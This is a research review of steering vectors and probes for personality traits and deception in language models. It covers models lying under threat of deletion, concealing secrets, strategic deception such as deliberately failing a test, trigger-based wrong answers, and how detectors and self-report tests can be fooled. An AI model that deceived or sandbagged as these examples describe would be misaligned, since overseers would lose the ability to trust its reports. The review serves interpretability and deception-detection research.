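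This result shows impressive control, but it is weak evidence of isolation because the training target is everything the prompt does to the model, including any side effects.

Two other papers suggest that the first AxBench results were too pessimistic about simpler methods. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that sparse autoencoder features come close to LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, when researchers select and label the features more carefully. Xenos and colleagues' filtered vectors, which remove variation shared with other concepts, lost to prompting on AxBench but beat it in the researchers' other tests. In Gemma 2 9B, the vectors scored 82.4 for personality traits against 70.4 for prompting, and 89.4 against 76.7 for emotions. On TruthfulQA, the prompt lowered the score from 79.5 to 71.9, while the vector raised it to 92.2. The vectors had an advantage in these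 comparisons, because the researchers tuned the vectors' strength for each concept, whereas the prompt was a single short instruction.

Another reason AxBench may favour prompts is that many of its concepts are topics or types of word, such as "terms related to apple trees", and a model can easily mention apple trees when asked. A trait such as sycophancy depends less on content than on how the model responds to what the user has written.

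In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared prompts and steering vectors across 50 behaviours of different kinds. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 and used GPT-4.1 to score how strongly each reply showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
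| Misalignment, such as deception and manipulation | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply facts. To sound like Marie Curie, a model has to use facts about her life and work. Her name in a prompt helps the model retrieve them, while a vector averaged over many activations probably keeps her general manner but loses most of the detail.

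Steering had a small advantage on personality and misalignment, but it made the model's answers much less coherent and relevant. Averaged over all the behaviours, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the user's question was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. This damage may explain some of steering's apparent successes. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but a model that no longer answers the question is likely to make false statements whether or not the vector encodes a tendency to invent things. Other layers or better vectors might have done less harm, since Bas and Novak tested only one layer of one model.

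### Describing a trait and acting on it

A judge that scores written replies can tell whether a model sounds extraverted or cautious, but it is less clear whether the model also behaves that way when making decisions. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models standard personality questionnaires and tasks that psychologists use to measure behaviour. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma on its own, then saw the same dilemma with a user's conflicting opinion. Its score was how often it switched to agree with the user.

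Without a prompt asking for a trait, the questionnaires predicted behaviour poorly. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction that human studies predict, compared with 50% by chance. For the largest Qwen model the figure was 82%, so questionnaires may predict behaviour better in more capable models.

The researchers then told the models to take on an agreeable personality, using three styles of prompt. They measured the effect by testing how well each score could be used to tell whether the prompt was present. A coefficient of 0 means that the score provides no information about this.

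| Personality in the prompt | Coefficient for the matching questionnaire score | Coefficient for the related behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

The prompts changed how the models described themselves but barely changed what they did. Even on the questionnaires, the prompts also changed traits they weren't meant to target. The prompt for self-regulation had a larger effect on conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than on self-regulation, and it made the models rate themselves as less agreeable and less open.

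The two halves of the test are arguably not equally hard. A model told it is agreeable can answer a question about its agreeableness by repeating the prompt, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to give way on a moral dilemma. If the researchers had told the models to defer to the user, they would probably have deferred. The study therefore shows that asking for a broad trait doesn't reliably produce the specific behaviour that goes with the trait in people, but it doesn't show that prompts cannot change behaviour.

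The gap could be a quirk of prompting, since a questionnaire and a task put the model in different situations. Kocielnik and colleagues used the same vectors in both, so their study of risk-taking can test this. They built the vectors with nine methods, which fall into four families by the source of their examples. They measured behaviour in two gambling games. In one, the model chose how many cards to turn over when some carried a penalty, and in the other, it chose how far to inflate a balloon that might burst. They divided each effect by the standard deviation of the effects of random vectors and counted anything above 3.5 as real.

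| Source of the vector | Typical effect on choices | Typical effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task, such as "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a person who takes risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of people, whether or not the descriptions mentioned risk, passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and none of 40 choice tests. The researchers also built vectors from the model's own choices. They sorted game positions by how many cards the model was inclined to turn over and took the difference in activations. These vectors passed all 16 choice tests but had little effect on the questionnaires. The gap between reports and behaviour therefore isn't only an effect of prompting.

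The two kinds of vector were also nearly perpendicular. When the researchers added a vector for riskier choices and subtracted one for riskier self-descriptions, or the reverse, choices and self-descriptions moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could make it describe itself as cautious while it made risky choices, which is a serious problem for any safety test that relies on a model's self-descriptions.

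When Kocielnik and colleagues applied the own-choice vectors to the other game, only 7% of the effect remained, so we can't conclude that the vectors isolated risk-taking. A vector from the card game may represent little more than "turn over more cards". None of the nine methods found a general direction for risk-taking, but further work may still find one, since the study covers only single decisions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

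### Vectors built from instructions

Many steering vectors are built from prompts, so they can have the same problems. Heyman and Vandeputte describe the standard procedure for building persona vectors, which are steering vectors for personality traits. Researchers write five instructions that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite, and combine each with 20 questions. They sample ten replies to each combination, which gives 1,000 replies of each kind, and then take the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that the original method also relied on a system prompt to bring out the trait. The 53-trait audit in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) still uses opposing instructions, and Bas and Novak used them for all 50 of their behaviours.

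Both sets of replies follow an instruction, so the mere presence of an instruction should largely cancel in the subtraction. Other differences do not cancel. The two instructions contain different words. A chat model is also normally kind, so an instruction to be evil makes it act out of character, while an instruction to be kind does not. The vector may therefore be a mixture:

v = trait + wording of the instruction + playing a part

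This is the same kind of confound as formality in the earlier toy example. It is just as hard to see from the steered output, because a model playing an evil character also writes evil replies. Researchers often use a judge to discard replies that don't show the trait, which ensures that the first term is present but doesn't remove the other two.

To measure the effect of wording, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for things that might accompany an instruction to take risks, such as large quantities, the vocabulary of the game and the format of the answer, and removed them from the steering vectors. Vectors from task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on choices, while vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. The remaining effect of the instruction vectors was no larger than that of the random controls at any steering strength tested. Most of their loss came from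 removing cues about quantity, which makes sense given that one of the instructions was "Flip as many cards as possible".

They also tested the persona-vector method. They prompted the models to play a "risk-seeking and bold" character and averaged the activations over the replies. The resulting vector did not change choices more than the random controls did, in any of the four models or in either game. For this trait, at least, the method seems to capture how a model writes when it plays a risk-taker.

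Researchers can partly fix this by deleting the instruction, running the replies through the model again, and recording the activations from that second run. The instruction's words then can't affect the activations directly, but the model still wrote the replies because it was told to show the trait. It is better to collect examples in which the model shows the trait without being asked. This matters a great deal for lying, because a vector made from lies that researchers requested may not capture the lies a model tells unprompted. Spontaneous examples are harder to find, and they need to come from several different tasks. Otherwise the vector may encode the task, as seems to have happened with the cards.

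## Deception as a direction

Researchers use "deception" to mean several things, which partly explains why the evidence looks contradictory. In one 2026 study, adding a vector made a large model lie fluently. In another, a small model's lies were easy to distinguish from its honest answers, but adding the difference between them produced nonsense.

### Mistakes, instructed lies and lies with a purpose

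*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia because it learned the wrong answer is therefore not lying. The paper defines a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing is pushing it to lie.

In an instructed lie, the model gives an answer it knows is wrong because the prompt tells it to. Strategic deception also requires a purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines it as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. For example, a model might deliberately fail a test because it expects a high score to delay its release.

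A truth direction separates true statements from false ones, while a deception direction separates lies from honest answers. An honesty direction is a deception direction with the sign reversed. If a researcher tells a model to lie about the false statement "Paris is in Spain", the lie is "True", so a truth direction and a deception direction should give different readings.

The main experiments use these kinds of example:

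| Example | What it contains |
|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities, animals and chemical elements | False statements, with nobody lying |
| A question with the instruction to answer deceptively | Instructed lies |
| A bluffing game in which the model must invent a false answer to win | Instructed lies, though the model chooses the content |
| A threat to delete the model if it tells the truth | Lies with a purpose, but the prompt supplies the purpose and asks for the lie |
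| A safety report that will lead to heavy fines if it is accurate | Lies with a purpose that nobody explicitly asked for |

Liars' Bench, a large collection of lies from four open models, includes instructed lies, a trading bot's false reports to its boss, and false denials of dangerous knowledge. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail when researchers move them from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript contains no sign of the lie.

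### Honesty directions in 2023

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Zou and colleagues compared activations under honest and dishonest instructions, and used the main direction of difference to detect dishonesty and steer the model. These results made honesty look like a single direction that researchers could measure and change.

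Later work found that many such directions depended on the examples used to find them. For instance, some probes failed when the statements changed from "is" to "is not". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes and found that they differed mainly in their training data. Some of the probes that developers had presented as deception probes were in effect lie detectors.

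### Why confirmed examples are hard to get

Researchers need correctly labelled examples to test a deception detector. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception, and that collecting them is harder than it looks.

One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could test this by having the owner look sceptical and seeing whether the dog tries something else. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably carrying out a trained response, without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

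Role-play also makes deception hard to identify, because an author who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has to tell the president whether it is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it surrounded the dialogue with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist would. MASK would label this reply dishonest. When researchers asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer.

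A third problem is that a prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. But in the MASK scenarios, it almost always dropped the character when they told it to stop role-playing. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then Gemini was being honest when it said "I am Qwen", even though the statement was false.

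A deliberately wrong answer can easily be mislabelled as deception. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was given a question about viruses, with a warning that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon and an instruction to reply with a single letter. It chose a wrong letter, but often went on to explain that its reply was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". A model that was trying to fool the user would not have revealed this, unless it was bad at deceiving people.

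Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers could label a reply deceptive when the model states there that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept that this works for current models, but it can't show whether a detector would catch deception that the model never writes down. They also considered training a known belief into a model and then having it lie, though someone would still have to check that the model holds the belief. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested detectors on models fine-tuned to lie, whose beliefs the researchers had checked. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models, while another language model that read the written reasoning still did well.

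The objection is weaker for steering than for detection. A researcher can choose questions that the model reliably answers correctly, add the vector, and check whether the answers become false. False answers alone would not show whether the model is lying, confused, or writing fiction.

### Lying under threat

In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) looked for strategic deception in QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers. They gave the model a factual statement and a yes-or-no question about it. In the threatening version of the prompt, they told the model that it would be deleted if it answered truthfully and stay operational if it lied. It lied at least 60% of the time in every category of fact.

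To build the vectors, the researchers compared activations at the last token of the threatening prompt with those from a neutral prompt, and took the main direction of variation at each of the model's 64 layers. Used as a detector, these vectors reached 89% accuracy. They then added the vectors at layers 39 to 55, with a strength of 15, to a prompt that said the model could always choose to lie or be honest. The rate of lying rose from 0 to 40%, and another 8% of replies broke the required format.

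The model's written reasoning often contained the correct answer even when its final answer was false. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that Nestlé has its headquarters in Switzerland and the possibility that the user wanted a lie, and the model then answered that they were in Mexico. In another, the reasoning alternated between honesty and lying and ended with the conclusion that the model should say bats are mammals, but the model answered "No".

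Only one half of each contrast pair contained a threat, so the vector may partly encode the threat. That could also explain much of the detection accuracy. The test compared threatening prompts with prompts that offered a choice, and the unsteered model never lied on the latter, so a classifier that recognised only the threat could have done well. Wang and colleagues also report no random-direction control for the steering. Such a control matters with yes-or-no questions, because a model that answers at random is wrong half the time.

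In a second experiment, the model played professionals with something to hide, and a judge model scored its replies from 0 (truthful) to 1 (deceptive).

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Told it could lie or be honest | 0.70 |
| Same prompt, steered towards honesty | 0.59 |
| Same prompt, steered towards deception | 0.83 |
| Told to be honest, no steering | 0.53 |

Asking the model to be honest worked slightly better than steering. The deceptive replies also show why someone should read the text as well as the scores. When a user asked why a wall was sagging, the steered model joked that the wall was settling into its "new personality" and that a collapse would create a fashionable open-plan room. The judge scored this reply at 0.95, but it seems unlikely to fool a homeowner.

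### Rift and the direction that would not write

*Rift* (Nyoma, June 2026) reported strong detection of deception but a complete failure to steer. The detection experiment used 24 facts and three small models from different families, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Nyoma got lies by telling each model to play a fiction game in which the correct answer was wrong, and honest answers by asking short, direct questions.

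Activations from different models are not directly comparable because each model has its own set of dimensions. Nyoma therefore ran 48 neutral prompts through every model and described each activation by its cosine similarity to those 48 reference points. A probe trained on one model's descriptions could then be used on another's, with an average AUC of 0.933 across the six pairings.

AUC, the area under a curve that plots detection against false alarms, measures how well a score ranks examples. An AUC of 0.933 means that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 93.3% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A probe with a high AUC can still be unusable as a lie detector. Al Zami and colleagues describe one with an AUC of 0.936 that caught none of 139 lies at a threshold chosen to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

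The average fell to 0.821, still well above chance, when the probe was tested on both a new model and a new way of eliciting lies, the bluffing game. To check the effect of prompt length, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the longer lie prompts. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, but transfer to and from Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The padding may have disturbed Phi-3 for reasons unrelated to lying, so this result remains unexplained.

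Nyoma tested steering only on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using eight factual questions that the model normally answered correctly. The vector was the mean difference between activations for lies and for honest answers. Adding it never produced a specific, plausible false answer to any of the eight questions, at any layer or strength. It had at first seemed to work on all eight because the correct word no longer appeared in the reply, but the replacements were implausible, such as "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest. At moderate strengths, the model only became unsure. Subtracting the vector while the model was lying did not restore the correct answer in any of the eight cases.

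Nyoma concludes that deception in these models is readable but not writable. One problem is that the probe and the steering vector are different objects. The 0.933 comes from a classifier that used 48 similarity scores, while the steering vector is a difference-in-means in Qwen's own activations. The sample is also only eight facts. An intervention that worked a quarter of the time would still fail on all eight in about 10% of experiments (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10).

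Steering had some success elsewhere in the study. Nyoma fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, to give wrong answers after a trigger. Steering it towards honesty raised the average number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10 out of 20.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar gap between detection and control for invented facts, in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One direction perfectly separated real names from fake ones, but steering with it barely changed the models' behaviour. Its cosine similarity with the direction that made them refuse was only 0.12 to 0.20. Rotating it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60%, so a direction that fails to steer a model may be close to one that succeeds.

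### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested whether Llama 3.1 70B's instructed lies resemble its spontaneous ones. Each system prompt stated a fact, and the user asked about it. In the instructed set, the prompt included an instruction to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous set, it included a reason to deceive but no such instruction. For example, the model had to compile a factory's safety log, and an honest account of an injury would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. Luikham distinguished fabrication (saying something false) from omission (leaving out relevant facts).

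While the model was replying, the directions for instructed and spontaneous lies had cosine similarities of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. The two kinds of lies therefore seem to be only partly alike.

Probes transferred better from spontaneous lies to instructed ones than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous replies classified instructed replies with 98% accuracy, while the best probe in the other direction reached 89%. The gap was much larger when the probe had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed replies correctly classified almost every honest reply but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, so it would miss most lies if used to monitor a deployed model.

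In the steering tests, the advantage was mostly reversed. Luikham added or subtracted each vector at layers 19 to 32 and had a judge model score the replies from 0 to 100 for deception. The last column shows the range for six random vectors.

| Prompt and type of deception | No steering | Instructed vector | Spontaneous vector | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adding the vector** | | | | |
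| Reason to lie, fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 |
| Reason to lie, omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 37.1–51.7 |
| Told to be honest, fabrication | 0.4 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Told to be honest, omission | 2.3 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 3.6–5.3 |
| **Subtracting the vector** | | | | |
| Reason to lie, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1–10.5 |
| Reason to lie, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7–59.9 |
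| Told to fabricate | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7–92.3 |
| Told to omit | 79.9 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 79.3–81.0 |

This is the best evidence so far that a vector can make a model lie or stop it from lying. Every real vector moved the score in the intended direction and beat all six random ones. The judge rated the steered replies between 82 and 100 for coherence. Luikham rated damaged text much more harshly than the judge did, so these scores are probably somewhat too high, but they rule out the kind of collapse that Nyoma saw.

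Because the model rarely fabricated without being told to, Luikham also looked separately at the scenarios in which it had done so. Subtracting the instructed vector made 97% of these replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous vector made 86% honest. Random vectors made 35% honest on average, which shows that almost any disturbance can remove some lies.

Probes detected deception best on the tokens of the reply, but the most effective steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was right only 53% of the time. Vectors from the reply tokens were less effective and did more damage. When Luikham subtracted them, perplexity rose from 4.8 to between 14 and 65, whereas subtracting the vectors from the prompt raised it to between 7 and 9.

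The last token of an instructed prompt may encode the instruction itself. Adding the vector would then resemble inserting "answer deceptively" into a prompt that doesn't contain it, much as a function vector supplies a task. This would explain why the instructed vector is strong, but not why the spontaneous vector works, since its prompts contain no such instruction. At layer 35, the two prompt vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.052 and 0.008. As with refusal, different directions seem to lead to the same behaviour.

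Another explanation, from Luikham, is that spontaneous lies may leave fainter traces, so a probe trained to detect them can also detect more obvious lies. Both explanations are guesses, and the study covers only one model, using scenarios written by another model. The word "spontaneous" is also debatable, since a model that reads about heavy fines may treat this as an implied instruction to lie.

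### Lies and honest answers with the same words

If lies and honest answers use different words, a detector can learn the words instead of the deception. Al Zami and colleagues avoided this by using cases where the lie and the honest answer are the same sentence. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model answers a hazardous question with "I do not know the answer". This is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer, and honest otherwise.

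They first tested directions built from personas, by subtracting the average activation for honest characters from the average for deceptive ones. One direction used characters who pretend not to know things. In Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 88% of the lies, nearly all of which were false denials of knowledge. But it also flagged 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge, so it was detecting denials of knowledge rather than lies.

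On 78 lies and 112 honest replies with exactly the same wording, the three main persona directions had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72. All three scored below the best 2.5% of a thousand random directions, which had AUCs of 0.733 or more.

They then built a knowledge direction by giving the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and writing the same denial into its reply each time. Since the wording was constant, the difference had to come from the questions. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above the random range in both. It was barely above the range in Qwen and failed in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The questions still differed in topic, so the direction may not measure knowledge alone.

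The persona directions were better at steering than this test suggests. The researchers gave Llama 27 scenarios with an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it, and scored each reply from 0 to 1 for disclosing the fact. Adding a persona direction cut the average from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions had no such effect. But the replies also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have worked by changing the speaker's style. In an earlier run, which used other prompts and set the steering strength differently, the persona directions had no more effect than random ones.

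### Which parts of a probe affect the answer

A probe direction may contain some parts that the model uses and others that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated them with a sparse autoencoder. They studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B while the model, instructed to deceive, judged whether statements were true or false.

If each feature has a direction d and a strength f, and the probe's direction is w, the probe's reading is roughly

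w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + f₃(w·d₃) + …

The term w·d measures how closely a feature points along the probe. A feature that matches the probe closely still adds little to the reading if it is only weakly active. For example, a feature with w·d = 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with w·d = 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5.

The researchers ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly small changes in each feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers changed.

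| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. The model always gave a valid "True" or "False", so the changes weren't due to broken output. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects behaviour. The shared features account for about two-thirds of that effect.

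However, removing the shared features made the model answer "False" more often rather than more honestly. In a run with 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to make the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that answer is a lie. When the model had ignored the instruction and correctly called a statement true, removing them could turn an honest answer into a false one.

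The method also depends on how much of the probe's signal the autoencoder preserves. When Tiwari and colleagues tried a second probe, which detects code written to cheat a test, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the signal, so they could not draw conclusions about the rest. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) instead selected features by their effect on behaviour, and found 112 that switch a model between hiding and revealing a secret when steered.

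### Why the steering results conflict

Chance is unlikely to explain why Nyoma's vector failed where others worked. If adding it had produced lies 40% of the time, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, eight failures in a row would occur in fewer than 2% of experiments (0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017). But Wang and colleagues counted a wrong "Yes" as a lie, while Nyoma required a plausible false answer to an open question. By Nyoma's looser criterion, all eight outputs were successes.

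Model size may matter. The successful experiments used models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, and Nyoma's model had 1.5 billion. A small model may be able to represent that a reply is false but not to compose a convincing alternative. However, no one has run the same steering test on small and large models, and the modest improvement in GPT-2 small suggests that a large model isn't strictly necessary.

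The prompts are a more likely cause. Luikham's instructed pairs used the same scenario and question with different instructions. Nyoma compared a fiction game with a direct question, so the vector probably contained a strong signal that the text was a story. One would expect adding that signal to produce "Harmony" and "Snowfall". A vector from the bluffing game did no better, but that game also differs from a plain question in many ways besides the lie.

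The test prompts also differed. In the other three studies, the prompts gave the model permission to lie, a reason to lie, or definitions of deception, whereas Nyoma asked for plain facts. A vector that increases a model's willingness to deceive may have little effect when the model has nothing to gain by lying. This can't explain why subtracting the vector failed, because the model was then following an instruction to lie, and Luikham's vectors suppressed instructed lying well.

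The effects of strength and layer are harder to separate. Luikham steered 14 layers and Wang and colleagues steered 17, which allows a smaller push at each layer. Nyoma appears to have steered one layer at a time. Al Zami and colleagues also steered at one layer and succeeded, so several layers aren't always necessary. Nyoma tried a range of strengths, but a vector that points in the wrong direction may not work at any strength. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) suggests that the opposite of lying may be a region instead of a point, and warns that a larger push can make the output less coherent without making it more truthful.

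Finally, deception may not be a single trait. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built separate prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, exaggeration and partial truth. Different kinds can have different representations, though some overlap heavily. Luikham's results fit this, since the directions for instructed and spontaneous lies overlap only partly. The most useful next experiment would repeat Luikham's matched prompts and random controls on models of several sizes, including Nyoma's, and test the same vectors on plain factual questions. If the small models then lied coherently, the problem in Rift was the vector, but if they still produced nonsense, model size would be the better explanation.

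## Circuits behind a trait

Even when a deception vector changes a model's behaviour as intended, it doesn't show which components write the signal into the residual stream, which components read it, or in what order they act. A researcher who knows the circuit can intervene on the components that write the signal instead of changing everything that passes through a layer, and can sometimes distinguish between explanations that predict the same steering result.

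### Writers and readers

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP, which contains thousands of neurons, then processes each token separately.

An attention head computes a query q from the current token and a key k from each one before it. The dot product q·k determines how strongly the head attends to each earlier token. A direction can therefore affect attention in two places, the current token's query and an earlier token's key.

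In a case Anthropic described in November 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. They found that harm-detection features in the keys combined with a refusal feature in the query to lower the correct answer's attention score, so the heads that needed to attend to it did not. Steering down the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. This result shows that the refusal feature contributes to the errors, but the researchers needed the circuit to see that its effect depends on harm-detection features at another token.

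The circuit also bears on whether the model was deliberately withholding the answer. Its accuracy of 48.1% is close to chance, which fits better with a model that can no longer identify the right answer than with one that identifies it and picks the other. But the score could also mean that only half of the statements were alarming enough to have an effect. The researchers presented the work as preliminary.

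### Finding a circuit

The search starts with a number, m, that measures the behaviour. For refusal, m might be the model's score for "Sorry" as the next word minus its score for "Sure". The circuit depends on this choice, because the search will miss any component that affects the trait without changing m.

Next, the researcher estimates how much each component contributes to m. Patching them one at a time is slow, since even a model with 7 billion parameters can have almost 800 attention heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few passes through the model:

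effect ≈ (a_source − a_base) · (gradient of m with respect to a)

Here a is the component's activation, and the gradient measures how fast m changes when a changes slightly. The estimate can fail if the model responds to large changes but not small ones. For example, the toy model from the discussion of refusal refuses when two numbers add up to more than 5. When both numbers are 3, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero, but setting either number to zero would stop the refusal.

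The researcher then keeps the components with the largest estimated effects and patches them for real, both to catch errors in the estimates and because components can have a different effect together than separately. A common way to score the result is faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the measure for the whole model, m(C) is the measure when only the circuit is intact, and m(∅) is the measure with everything ablated. Suppose the whole model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3, and the fully ablated model scores −1. Faithfulness is then (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the circuit accounts for 80% of the behaviour. A circuit that scores 5 would have a faithfulness of 1.2, which can happen if the researcher has left out components that hold the behaviour back.

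The score depends on how activations are ablated. Some researchers set them to zero and others replace them with an average. If switching from zeros to averages raised m(∅) from −1 to 2 and left the other two numbers unchanged, faithfulness would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Faithfulness also tests only whether the circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact.

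The first circuits consisted mostly of whole heads and layers, which are hard to interpret because each one does many things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely heavily on gender. The researchers found the circuit behind its decisions, and a person inspected each feature and marked those that concerned gender. After they removed these features, the classifier relied mainly on profession.

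This method is useful for confounds because it needs no biographies of female professors or male nurses. Two things that always occur together in the data are very hard to separate with a steering vector, but a person looking at a circuit can sometimes see both and remove one. However, the method relies on that person's judgement, and a classifier with two possible answers is much simpler than a trait in open conversation. Researchers may no longer need the autoencoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits.

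### Ten features for keeping a secret

Whereas a sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the model, a transcoder replaces the computation of a layer's MLP, predicting the MLP's output from its input using a few active features from a large set. Each feature reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, so researchers can calculate how strongly one feature drives another in a later layer and draw the links as a graph.

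*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* applies this to Qwen3-4B. In each of 100 prompts, the developer's instructions contained a secret word and a request to keep it hidden, and the user then asked for the word. The researchers counted a reply as deceptive if it didn't reveal the word. This definition is broad because it includes open refusals, which don't mislead the user.

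To find the features, the researchers started from words in the prompt such as "hidden" and "confidential" and followed the links forward to the output. They noted features related to secrecy, concealment or negation, and kept those that flipped a reply when steered. Of the 112 features they collected, ten appeared in 55% to 95% of the prompts. Steering those ten down made the model reveal the secret word in every case where it had withheld it. Steering them up made the model withhold the word in only 21% of the cases where it had revealed it.

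The graph of links among the ten features had two hubs, which the researchers labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information". Each was an input far more often than the other eight features were (60% versus an average of 16%). The researchers therefore predicted that this pair would have an unusually large effect, and compared it with all 28 pairs of the other eight.

| Intervention | The two hubs | Average of the other pairs |
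|---|---|---|
| Steering down, secret kept → revealed | 100% | 45.8% |
| Steering up, secret revealed → kept | 17.3% | 3.7% |

The prediction was a good test of the circuit, because the researchers derived it from the links and it could have failed. The statistical evidence is weaker than their reported p < 0.001 suggests. A given pair has a one in 29 chance of ranking first among 29 pairs by luck, or about 0.03, so the smaller figure must rest on an assumption about how the effects are distributed. The researchers also used the same 100 prompts to build the circuit and to test it.

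The two halves of the table also differ in reliability. A reply counted as revealing the secret only if it contained the exact word, which broken text would not. Any other reply counted as keeping the secret, so some of the successes from steering up could be gibberish. Steering the ten features up also made the model reveal half of the secrets it had been keeping, the opposite of what concealment features should do. This suggests that the strength, five times each feature's normal activation, was disruptive.

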